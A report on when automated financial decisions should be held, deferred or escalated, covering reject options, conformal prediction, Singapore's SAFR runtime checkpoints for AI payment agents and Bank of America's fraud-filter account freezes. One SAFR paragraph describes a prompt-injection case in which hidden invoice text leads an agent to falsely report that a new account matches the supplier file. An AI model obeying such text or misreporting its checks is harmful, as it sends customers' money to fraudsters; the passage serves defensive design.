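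The bank could use this method to work through a backlog, but not to get through the outage itself, since it would mean deciding more cases automatically while the check is down. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a chatbot that passes unresolved requests to human staff, and proposes a policy that adjusts spending on the chatbot to the length of the queues. The policy beat simpler ones in simulations, but the same objection applies to it. In the model, the backlog also keeps growing under any policy if the chatbot leaves more requests unresolved than staff can handle, and in an outage it may leave every request unresolved.

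If the scoring model is down, nobody can sort the queue by risk, so sending cases to a human is not a sufficient fallback. The plan also has to set priorities using information that does not depend on the failed component, such as the legal deadline, the applicant's hardship or the date of the application.

The plan also needs a reduced service that staff can deliver at the expected volume. For example, reviewers might check only identity, income and existing debts, and only for loans below $5,000. If this shorter review took a third of the usual time, 35 people could complete 3,675 a day.

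That still leaves 6,325 applications a day, so the plan needs a limit on intake. A bank can close its online form for the day or give new applicants a later date. A benefit agency generally can't turn claimants away, so it may need to make provisional payments or borrow staff from other offices. Someone must have the authority to take these steps as soon as the backlog reaches a set size, such as one day's work.

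### When the probabilities are wrong

The cut-offs work only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the applicants given a 3% chance of default do default. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real model supplies. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 2% chance of default when the true figure is 6%. The system approves the loan because it calculates an expected cost of $160, but the real expected cost is $480, more than twice the cost of a review.

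As a partial remedy, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. A lender can also correct its scores by comparing past scores with actual defaults. However, the lender sees repayment records only for the loans it approved, so it has little evidence of how well calibrated high scores are.

Even a well-calibrated model can make a confident prediction about an applicant unlike any in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where similar past cases turned out differently, from novelty, where the training data contained few or no similar cases. A cut-off on the model's probability is designed for ambiguity. It refers an applicant with a 40% predicted chance of default, but it may approve a seasonal worker with three foreign employers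 because the model extrapolated from salaried staff and predicted a 1% chance.

*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) examined abstention in a model that learned from some families of chemical structure and then predicted the properties of molecules from others. Its abstentions tracked disagreement among the known results for similar molecules more closely than they tracked how unfamiliar a molecule was. Credit data may behave differently, but a lender should not assume that low confidence will flag unusual applicants. It needs a separate check for them, such as a rule that refers any application with a type of document or employment that was rare in the training data.

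Neither check would reliably catch the misread payslip. An income of $48,000 a month makes the applicant look very safe, so the scoring model would probably give her a very low chance of default. The reject option is for cases where the model's prediction is uncertain given the data it receives, but here the data are wrong.

### Which groups referral helps and burdens

Average results can hide large differences between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained standard models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and let the models abstain when their confidence was low. On all five, average accuracy improved as the models abstained more. But accuracy improved less for the group that started with the lowest accuracy, and sometimes it fell.

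In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, researchers let a model abstain on half of the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a test of predicting hair colour from photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers about that group were more likely to be wrong.

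The cause was a misleading shortcut in the training data. One model had to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube. A model that learns to look for the tube will miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because they may not have received a diagnosis or treatment. The model doesn't abstain on them because its confidence in the wrong answer is high.

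When Jones and colleagues first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention improved accuracy for all groups. This approach requires group labels in the training data, which a lender may not have. None of the five datasets involved credit, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown.

Too many referrals can also harm particular groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hypothetical credit model under UK law. Applicants from groups that lenders have underserved may have shorter or patchier credit histories, so the model is less certain about them. Applying the same cut-off to everyone then sends more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination,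 unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would have to show that referral reduces errors and that no less discriminatory method would suffice.

The evidence on human review makes this harder to show. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most lenders' overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. They prefer showing the reviewer an uncertain prediction with a warning, which they call selective friction, to hiding the prediction. In their example a person decides every application, so the warning doesn't create a separate, slower track. But in a pipeline that approves most applicants automatically, a referred applicant still has to wait, whether or not the reviewer sees the prediction.

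For each group of applicants, a lender needs to track the share it refers for human review, how long those applicants wait, and the error rates of both automatic and human decisions. Only the error rates can show whether a low referral rate means that the model is accurate for that group or that it makes mistakes with high confidence.

### Learning to defer

Under Chow's rule, a system leaves a case undecided when the model is too unsure. In methods called learning to defer, the system refers a case when a person is likely to do better on it than the model. For example, a model may be 70% sure about a self-employed applicant, but referral will not help if the available reviewer is right about such applicants only 60% of the time.

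Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. Wu and colleagues compared two language models on multiple-choice questions. One scored 47% overall and the other 32%, but the lower-scoring model was better at college chemistry. Likewise, a loan officer with an average record may be the best person to read farm accounts.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) comes closest to a regulated decision. Its method estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to make an error on each case, then assigns the cases to minimise total cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The nine analysts in each test team were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how real analysts would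 perform.

More recent methods relax some of the requirements. Wu and colleagues' system learns the strengths of each person or model as it assigns work, and outperformed random assignment in tests that included human annotators. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system pay for extra information for the chosen expert. A bank could use the same idea to order a tax record before a reviewer opens the file.

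Wu and colleagues assume that the system learns the right answer after every decision and, in their main analysis, that it does so immediately. A lender may wait years for a borrower's outcome, and it never gets one for a refused applicant. If it judges reviewers only by defaults on approved loans, the strictest reviewer may look like the best, and the system will send that person more cases. The lender would need another source of evidence, such as a second reviewer who independently decides a random sample of the refusals.

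### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. It works with almost any model, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

Suppose the bank sets aside 999 past loans that it did not use to train the model. For each loan, it subtracts the probability the model gave the actual outcome from 1, so a high score means the outcome was unexpected. The bank wants the outcomes it keeps for a new applicant to include the true one 90% of the time, so it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th. If that score is 0.70, the bank keeps every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

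An applicant with a 10% chance of default gets the set "repay", and the system approves the loan. One with an 80% chance gets the set "default", and the system refuses it. At 40%, the set contains both outcomes, so the case goes to a person. With a stricter threshold, the set can also be empty because neither outcome is probable enough, and Singh and colleagues refer those cases too. They interpret an empty set as a sign of an unusual applicant, but with only two outcomes it can just mean that the model is close to 50–50, so the system still needs a separate check for unusual applicants.

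The 90% guarantee applies to the sets, not to the automatic decisions. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants get a set with both outcomes. Those sets always contain the true outcome, so all 10 permitted errors could fall among the other 60 applicants. About 17% of the automatic decisions would then be wrong, even though 90% of all the sets contained the true outcome.

The guarantee is also an average over all applicants. If 5% of them default, the sets could leave out the true outcome for every defaulter and still be right 95% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that this problem was common when they tested the standard method on 15 datasets in which one class was rarer than the other. The target was 90%, but on average the sets contained the true answer for only 30.5% of cases in the rarer class. For defaults among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, the figure was 57.7%.

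The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each class, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. It raised average coverage of the rarer class to 92.2%, and coverage of the Taiwanese defaults to 90.3%. But the average share of cases that needed human review rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. At that rate, the bank with 10,000 applications a day would need 110 reviewers instead of 35. Singh and colleagues also report lower overall costs, but the figures in their text and tables conflict, so the coverage results are more useful.

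A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average loss instead of the share of wrong sets. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that the loss must have an upper limit and move in only one direction as the threshold changes. A bank could use this method to limit its average loss per application, counting a bad approval four times as much as a wrongful refusal.

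These guarantees all assume exchangeability, meaning that new and past cases come from the same mix, so shuffling them together would make no difference. A recession, a new loan product or a change in the application form can break this assumption. In the molecule study, conformal guarantees were useful only when the past data resembled the new molecules, and getting such data meant testing some of the new molecules first.

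*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which applies the method to language models that judge conversations, suggests monitoring the thresholds on recent cases and recalculating them when they drift too far. This takes little computation but requires recent cases with known answers. A lender may not see many of the defaults caused by a recession until months after it began, so the lender should widen the referral band, or stop automatic approvals for the affected customers, before the new data arrive.

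### Recording a case as undecided

The paper on conversation judges leaves open what should happen to the cases the models decline. At a minimum, each case needs a status that nobody can confuse with a pass. Suppose a fraud check goes down for an hour and 400 applications go through without it. If the database has only a yes-or-no field for fraud that defaults to "no", those applications look identical to those the check cleared. Loan officers may approve them, auditors may count them as checked, and the bank may later train a new model on them as examples of honest applicants. Citigroup's trading screen had a similar flaw because it replaced a missing price with −1.

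In *R-BED*, an untested framework for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) classifies claims as "supported", "refuted" or "unresolved" and warns that "unresolved is not synonymous with safe". A claim returns to "unresolved" if the evidence for it becomes invalid. Srivastava applies this three-way distinction to claims about whole systems, such as whether a refund limit works, but it suits individual cases equally well. Each check on a loan should start as "undetermined" and change only when the check reports a result, and the payment step should accept only "passed". A crashed check then leaves the loan on hold even if nobody notices the crash. SAFR, a Singaporean design for checking AI agents in finance, also has a separate "escalate" outcome.

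The status alone doesn't tell anyone what to do next. Srivastava's evidence records include an owner, a review date and an optional expiry date. A record for an undecided loan could adapt these as follows:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Undetermined since 2:10 p.m. on 3 March |
| Reason | Income on the payslip does not match the bank statements |
| Evidence missing | Tax record or confirmation from the employer |
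| Owner | A named loan officer, with a named deputy |
| Next step | Officer calls the employer by noon on 4 March |
| Applicant informed | Yes, with the reason for the delay and a contact |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. on 6 March |
| If the deadline passes | Case moves to the head of lending, who must decide it that day |

The system should choose its reason for leaving a case undecided from a short list, so that the bank can count the cases and spot patterns. Ambiguous scores, unfamiliar documents and outages call for different responses. If 300 cases suddenly have the reason "affordability check unavailable", someone has to escalate the system failure as well as the cases. The system should also state exactly what evidence is missing, for example "tax record missing" rather than "needs review", so that the reviewer knows what to request and doesn't have to start again.

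As with an alert, the owner must be a particular person with the authority to act, not a shared inbox. When the owner goes on leave, the case should move to the deputy automatically.

The bank also has to choose in advance what happens when the deadline passes. If it approved cases automatically, a fraudster could succeed by waiting for the queue to overflow. Automatic refusal would turn away honest applicants because the bank was slow, and the bank would have no true reason to give in the refusal letter. The safest general choice is to pass the case to someone more senior, who must decide it on the available evidence or record why it needs one more extension.

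If the applicant has not sent a document after a reminder, the bank can close the case as incomplete and let the applicant reopen it. It should count these closures separately from refusals, since nobody has judged whether the applicant would repay. The bank shouldn't close the case if its own outage caused the delay. The law sets some deadlines regardless of the bank's internal plan, as Bank of America's fraud filter illustrates.

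Managers should see the number of undecided cases each day, broken down by age and reason. The average time to a decision can be misleading because it covers only finished cases. If reviewers clear the easy files first, the average improves even though the difficult files are still waiting.

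## Singapore's runtime checks for AI agents in finance

An AI agent that pays invoices may send the money within a second of deciding to, whereas a lender can leave a loan undecided for days. To hold a doubtful payment, a bank needs a checkpoint between the agent's decision and the transfer. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such a checkpoint with a group of banks and payment firms, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Runtime is when a system does live work, after testing and before audits.

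SAFR is an industry proposal. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of supervisory expectations, and it does not indicate what MAS might require later. SAFR therefore places no duties on banks.

According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), eight industry members were behind the 22-page paper, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Treblle sells software that monitors the requests programs send each other, so it has a commercial reason to stress how much monitoring SAFR needs, but the article also quotes the paper at length. The paper makes three criticisms of current practice. Banks test models before use and audit them afterwards, but nobody checks an agent's action as it happens. Each institution has built its own guardrails, which do not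 work with anyone else's. Escalation usually means "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails are an example of this kind of escalation.

### The four components

Under SAFR, an agent must fill in a "governance envelope" before acting, a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. One field describes the action, such as a payment with its amount and destination. Another, the action trace, lists the software tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. The envelope then passes through four components. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, sets them out in order.

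The agent identity component checks the agent against its entry in a register. This check comes first because the bank can't rely on a customer's permission if it can't tell which agent is using it.

The controls repository is the institution's rulebook. It combines internal policies, regulations, product rules and mandates, which are customers' instructions about what an agent may do for them. Boksic explains that some controls are generic, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, and give the same answer every time. Others are specific to AI, such as a check on the quality of the agent's evidence, and often give only a probability. An IMF note on AI agents in payments describes the same tension between agents' probabilistic decisions and payment infrastructure that requires definite answers.

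The disposition engine applies the relevant controls and chooses one of four outcomes:

- Auto-execute: the action goes ahead without human involvement.
- Observe: the action goes ahead, and the system flags it for monitoring.
- Escalate: the action waits for a person to decide.
- Deny: the action does not go ahead.

Five factors determine how strict the engine should be: whether the institution can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly a customer could suffer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action looks. Judging whether an action is unusual requires a record of the agent's normal behaviour, which a bank won't have for a newly installed agent.

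The audit log records every decision. It is append-only, so the system can add entries but not change old ones, and tamper-evident, so any alteration can be detected. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store with each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. If an entry is changed, it no longer matches the code stored with the next one.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to connect SAFR to an agent. With native integration, the agent itself produces the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the agent's outgoing requests, which suits agents that a bank already runs.

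### One supplier payment, four outcomes

Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent at its bank pay its suppliers. The company's mandate covers invoices from approved suppliers, up to S$20,000 each, until 31 December. Under its own rules, the bank lets through payments of up to S$10,000 to accounts it has paid before, flags larger ones, and sends any change to a supplier's account details to a person. These limits are invented, since SAFR leaves the rulebook's contents to each institution.

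The agent proposes to pay an invoice from a packaging supplier. Changing one detail at a time produces each outcome:

| What changes | Proposed payment | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S$8,000 to the usual account | Auto-execute | Within the mandate and the bank's limit |
| Amount | S$14,000 to the usual account | Observe | Within the mandate, but above S$10,000 |
| Payee | S$8,000 to a new account | Escalate | Account differs from the one on file |
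| Mandate | S$8,000 to the usual account on 2 January | Deny | Mandate expired on 31 December |

The S$14,000 payment leaves the company's account as quickly as the S$8,000 one. The flag helps only if someone reads it in time to recall the money or stop the next payment. Citigroup's 284 alerts had the same limitation. A cautious bank might use "observe" only for actions it can reverse, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts, and escalate unusual payments to anyone else.

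A new account number may be legitimate, but it is also a common sign of invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks for payment to a different account. The bank may never recover the money, so this payment has to wait even though the amount is ordinary.

The bank should deny the payment because the mandate has expired. The agent no longer has the customer's authority, and a bank employee can't supply it. The furniture maker can renew the mandate or pay the invoice itself. The bank has to tell the company about the denial promptly, or the company may first learn of the problem when an unpaid supplier complains.

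For the escalated payment, the approver might see this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay S$8,000 to the packaging supplier, account ending 4471 |
| Agent's reason | Invoice is due on 15 July |
| Action trace | Read the invoice, matched it to a purchase order, opened the supplier's file |
| Reason for escalation | The account on file ends in 9026 |
| Evidence missing | Supplier's confirmation, using the phone number already on file |
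| Deadline | Noon on 14 July, then a named deputy |

The governance envelope supplies the first three items, and the engine can identify which control stopped the payment. The bank itself would have to specify the missing evidence and the deadline. It should also tell the approver not to call the phone number on the invoice, since a fraudster would answer if the invoice were fake.

Boksic quotes the paper's list of what the log must capture: the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the outcome, the rules applied, the basis for the outcome and the time each stage took. For this payment, an investigator could later see that the engine detected the change of account at 10:02 and that the approver answered at 11:40. The bank should also record who approved the payment, what the supplier said on the phone, and whether the money moved.

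### When the checkpoint itself fails

An escalation or denial means a guardrail has tripped, but SAFR also adds new parts that can break. The accounts by Baker McKenzie, Rajah & Tann Asia, Fintech News Singapore and Boksic describe normal operation in some detail, but none gives a rule for an outdated rulebook, an unavailable engine, a log that cannot accept entries, an unresponsive approver or a series of small payments that together exceed a larger limit. The design still suggests an answer in several of these cases.

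According to Boksic, the white paper warns that an attacker could inject instructions that make an agent submit a false but internally consistent action trace to the engine. A fraudulent invoice might contain hidden text that leads the agent to report that the new account number matches the supplier's file. If the engine accepts that report, it auto-executes the payment. The 40% debt cap in the loan example failed for the same reason. The engine should look up the account number itself. Boksic also recommends an independent record of the agent's requests, which Treblle sells. Such a record would show whether the agent opened the supplier's file, but not whether it read the number correctly.

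#### An outdated rulebook

Suppose the furniture maker removes the supplier from its mandate at 9 a.m., but the controls repository copies new mandates only overnight. At 11 a.m. the engine approves a payment that the customer has forbidden. This is a miss, even though every component did what its developers intended.

The engine can avoid this by reading the mandate from its original source each time. For rules that change less often, the bank can assign an owner and an expiry date, which Citigroup's pandemic threshold lacked. If the engine still applies an outdated rule, SAFR's log would make the lookback much easier because it records the mandate and the rules behind each decision. The bank can then search for every payment approved under the old version, but only if each rule has a version number.

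#### An unavailable engine

According to Baker McKenzie, SAFR aims to ensure that no agent acts unless it has declared the action and the institution has authorised and assessed it. Taken literally, this means that the system must fail closed, but whether it does depends on how the bank connects it. A gateway stops every payment when it crashes, provided that the agent has no other route to the payment system. With native integration, an agent might carry on without the engine if the engine crashes. The bank should therefore configure the payment system to accept only transfers that the engine has recently approved. Otherwise the checkpoint could fail open, as PayPal's fraud filter reportedly did.

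Failing closed also does harm if wages or taxes are due that day, so the bank needs to list in advance the urgent payments that staff can make by hand. Once the engine is back, it has to recheck each waiting payment, because the company may have paid some invoices itself in the meantime.

If only one control is down, such as the model that judges the agent's evidence, the bank could allow small payments to familiar accounts under the fixed rules alone and hold the rest. Escalating everything would send approvers more payments than they could review.

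#### A log that cannot accept entries

If the log fails while the engine is working, the bank can still assess payments properly but can't prove later that it did. Rajah & Tann Asia says SAFR's checkpoints verify and record an agent's proposed actions before execution, which implies that a payment should wait until the log confirms the entry. A second log on separate equipment would keep a single failure from stopping all payments.

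A crash between the log entry and the transfer is harder to handle. The log shows an approved payment of S$8,000, but nobody knows whether the money left. If the agent tries again, the supplier may receive S$16,000. Giving each payment a unique number prevents this, because the payment system can refuse a number it has already processed. The bank can then compare the log with its account records to find approvals without payments and payments without approvals. Payments without approvals are more serious because they mean something bypassed the checkpoint.

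#### An approver who does not answer

The white paper criticises escalations without deadlines, which suggests that the engine is meant to set one. There also needs to be a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. If nobody has reviewed a payment by then, it can pass to someone more senior, as a loan does. If there is still no answer, the money should stay where it is, because paying an invoice late loses some goodwill and may incur a fee, whereas a transfer to a fraudster may be gone for good. The bank should warn the company before the invoice is due so that the company has time to pay another way.

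Approvals can also become outdated. Suppose the approver confirms the new account on Monday, but the agent sends the money on Thursday, after the company has suspended the supplier. The engine has to check the mandate again immediately before the transfer, and a human approval should expire after a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

#### Small payments that add up

The engine evaluates each action separately. If the agent makes 12 payments of S$9,500 to the same supplier in one day, each goes straight through because it is below the S$10,000 limit, even though they total S$114,000. Citigroup's hard blocks in London had the same weakness.

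*Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* focuses mainly on the agent's whole sequence of steps, which is the right unit to check here. SAFR can include such a check. Its generic controls include exposure limits, and 12 payments in a day should count as unusual for a supplier that normally sends one invoice a month. But the bank has to set limits on the totals for each payee, customer and agent, and over periods longer than a day. Otherwise the agent could avoid the limits by spreading the same S$114,000 over two weeks.

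The engine must also reserve the amount of each payment it approves before it checks the next one, and release that amount if the payment fails. Suppose the daily limit is S$50,000, the agent has spent S$44,000, and it proposes two payments of S$5,000 at once. If the engine checks both against the old total, each appears to bring spending to S$49,000, so both pass and the actual total reaches S$54,000.

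### Trials and the next phase

Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) groups the reported uses into three areas: making routine payments and managing company cash, reviewing documents for wealth managers, and drafting material for client-facing staff. The law firm repeats claims of greater efficiency and more consistent reviews, but neither it nor the other published summaries give measured results.

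The examples show that firms found SAFR usable in several kinds of work, but without figures they don't show that it stops bad payments. A useful trial would measure how many actions fell into each outcome, how many denied payments were legitimate, how many harmful ones went through, and how long approvers took. A trial in lending would also help. Boksic lists credit assessment among the five applications the paper names, but it is not among the three areas of reported use.

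Outsiders can now do some of this testing themselves. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS has released an open-source version of SAFR through its Future of Finance Institute. A bank could run it in a test environment, switch off the engine or the log, and see what happens to the waiting payments.

In November 2026 MAS announced a further phase, which will include a "know your agent" protocol. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that the protocol will let a bank check who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is. MAS also plans a controlled sandbox for live experiments in which agents will manage company cash and make payments. According to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, companies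 will set the mandates and banks will set the controls, much as in the furniture maker's case.

Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, asked in the same speech who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. The parties could use SAFR's log to establish that a payment broke the furniture maker's mandate, but not to decide whether the company, the bank or the agent's developer should cover the loss. They need to agree on that in their contracts before the agent makes its first payment.

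### Singapore's other AI frameworks

Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, nearly six months before SAFR appeared. The framework is not specific to finance and starts with general matters, such as what an agent consists of and how several agents work together. SAFR concentrates on the moment before a financial action takes effect.

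MAS's proposed guidelines on AI risk management matter more for a bank's legal position, because they set out what supervisors would expect of every financial institution. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) consulted on them from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Under the proposals, which explicitly cover AI agents, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and each institution would keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems. It would assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, then apply proportionate controls, including human oversight, monitoring, change management and checks on outside suppliers.

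The consultation text is not binding, so a bank should work from any final version that MAS issues. SAFR could supply some of the evidence such guidelines require, since its log would record when a person intervened and which rules applied. But a bank that installed all four components would still have to show that its staff kept the rulebook current and answered the escalations.

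## Bank of America's fraud filter and the time limits on undecided cases

Freezing an account harms the customer even before the bank reaches a decision, because the customer can't pay the rent while the freeze lasts. In 2020 and 2021 Bank of America froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people on unemployment benefits because an automated fraud filter had flagged them. Two US regulators penalised the bank on 14 July 2022: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces consumer finance rules, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Most of the detail comes from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied.

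### How the filter replaced investigation

Bank of America paid benefits onto prepaid debit cards for 12 states. Each state decided who qualified and sent the money, while the bank issued the cards and handled disputes. When cardholders reported withdrawals or purchases they had not made, the bank had to investigate. Until September 2020, its staff might compare the location of the transaction with the cardholder's home and habits, look at footage from the bank's own cash machines, or contact the cardholder.

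Claims surged that summer. From 28 September the bank ran new claims through the filter, which was probably a simple set of rules rather than AI. If a claim met any of three indicators, which the CFPB did not disclose, the bank skipped the investigation, recorded that no error had occurred and froze the account. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that establishing fraud would take "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable."

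When a fraud filter flags a case, that case should go to a person. Bank of America instead treated the flag as final, using it to decide both whether the customer's claim was true and whether the customer could use the account at all.

The freeze cut off the money already in the account, and the bank also refused new benefit payments. A cardholder who receives $450 a week would miss $2,700 in new benefits over six weeks, on top of whatever the account held. The CFPB found that people went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced foreclosure, the repossession of a car, or eviction, which returning the money later would not undo.

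The freeze also malfunctioned between 4 October and 2 December 2020, when the filter flagged accounts but the bank failed to freeze them. After discovering the fault, the bank froze those accounts in a batch on about 17 December, except those of customers who had asked it to reconsider or had already won. By then it had up to ten weeks of further card use to examine, which could have helped it separate genuine cardholders from criminals. When an institution repairs a broken control, it has a good opportunity to check whether the control's pending decisions are right.

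The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 California claims that it had already investigated and paid, decided that no error had occurred, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked. A lookback is supposed to improve on earlier decisions with better evidence, but the bank used only three indicators to override completed investigations.

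### Getting an account unfrozen

In California, the bank's refusal letters mentioned suspicious activity but not the freeze. From December 2020, it sent a second letter several days after freezing an account, though some customers never received one. Customers who phoned spent hours on hold, and some were wrongly told that the state had ordered the freeze.

To regain access to their frozen accounts, most Californians had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), not to the bank. In July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls each. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank met with EDD dozens of times that summer and phoned or emailed even more often, but never mentioned that it was about to freeze accounts and send their owners to EDD. Escalation works only if whoever receives the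 cases has the capacity to handle them, and the bank had every reason to know that EDD did not.

The bank made one exception to the queue, for customers in hardship whose complaints reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Help therefore depended on connections as well as need.

On 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A blocked card allows no transactions either, but the bank released the block once the customer proved her identity to it directly. The bank could have started with this milder measure, which didn't depend on anything learned in the previous six months. But until 8 June it kept rejecting claims solely because of the filter, so a customer could get her card working again and still not get the stolen money back.

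California cardholders could report a theft only by phone, through a claims team that closed on Sundays even though the bank advertised help around the clock. Cardholders nationwide waited an average of nearly two hours to reach that team in May and June 2020, and over an hour from September to December.

### The fraud the bank faced

According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the bank faced both identity thieves who robbed legitimate cardholders and other criminals who had obtained benefits by fraud and filed false claims to get more. Real and false claims start with the same kind of phone call, and if the bank refunds a criminal, the money may be gone before an investigation finishes. A bank spokesperson, quoted in The Wealth Advisor's *Bank of America Fined $225 Million*, pointed out that the states were responsible for approving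 applicants and that the government had acknowledged unprecedented criminal activity.

The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank wrongly rejected through the filter. It did not publish how many false claims the filter stopped, so readers cannot tell from the order how much fraud the bank prevented. But the bank had options between investigating every claim and trusting the filter.

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 claims are false, and a filter flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the genuine ones. It flags 2,400 + 700 = 3,100 claims, of which about 23% are genuine. Of the 6,900 claims it passes, 600 are false. If the average claim is $800, paying all 6,900 immediately would cost the bank $480,000 in false claims. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the official commentary on the US rule, lets a bank correct an account as the customer asks without investigating.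 If staff investigate only the flagged claims, and each person can handle ten a day, finishing within ten business days takes 31 people, compared with 100 for all 10,000 claims.

The law therefore allows a bank to pay a claim automatically, without looking into it, but not to refuse one that way.

### Findings, penalties and redress

The CFPB found five kinds of violation:

- The bank treated Californians unfairly by refusing their claims and freezing their accounts solely because of the filter.
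- It failed to conduct reasonable investigations of the roughly 188,000 claims nationwide.
- It abused its position by reversing the 11,000 refunds, because customers had no way to protect themselves against a decision they thought was final.
- It unfairly obstructed Californians who tried to report thefts by phone.
- It missed legal deadlines for investigating some Californians' claims and for crediting their accounts in the meantime.

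The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million for unfair or deceptive practices and for weaknesses in the programme's risk management and internal controls, bringing the total to the reported $225 million.

The bank also had to compensate customers for the transfers in claims it had wrongly refused, and pay a lump sum for the harm of losing access to an account. Anyone who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator for individual review. This redress was not owed to people whom a state had disqualified from benefits, or whose accounts the bank had frozen for certain other legal reasons. The CFPB expected the total to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The plan also had to cover people who no longer had an account. Finding everyone affected is a separate task, as Michigan's benefit-fraud system shows.

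The CFPB barred the bank from refusing a claim or freezing an unemployment card solely because of a fraud filter, but did not ban the filters themselves. The bank had to consider all relevant information, including its own records. Californians could now verify their identity with the bank, including at branches. The bank also had to assess the risk of another surge in cardholders.

*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reported that the OCC ended its order in June 2026. This is limited evidence that the bank repaired its system, because the OCC ends orders when a bank has complied with them, but also when the remaining requirements have become outdated or it has moved them into a new order (OCC, 2026). As of that month, the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* case page listed no end to the CFPB's order, which is due to run until at least July 2027.

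U.S. Bank also fell behind on investigations involving its unemployment cards. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) closed a case against the bank that included violations of the same rule on investigation deadlines. The law firm Orrick (2025) puts the penalty at $15 million.

### Regulation E's deadlines

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts. It gives a bank ten business days from the customer's report to investigate and decide whether an error occurred. An unauthorised transfer counts as an error.

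If the bank needs longer, it can take up to 45 calendar days from the report if it gives the customer a provisional credit within the first ten business days. This credit is a temporary refund of the disputed amount plus any interest. *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, adds that the bank must tell the customer about the credit within two business days and let her use all of it during the investigation. A credit paid into a frozen account would not meet the second requirement. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it has good reason to think the transfer was unauthorised and has met the rule's conditions for charging the customer.

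The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases at a shop, transfers started outside the United States, and transfers within 30 days of the account's first deposit. For those new accounts, the first deadline is also 20 business days instead of ten. The limit for cash machine withdrawals stays at 45 days, even if the machine is inside a shop.

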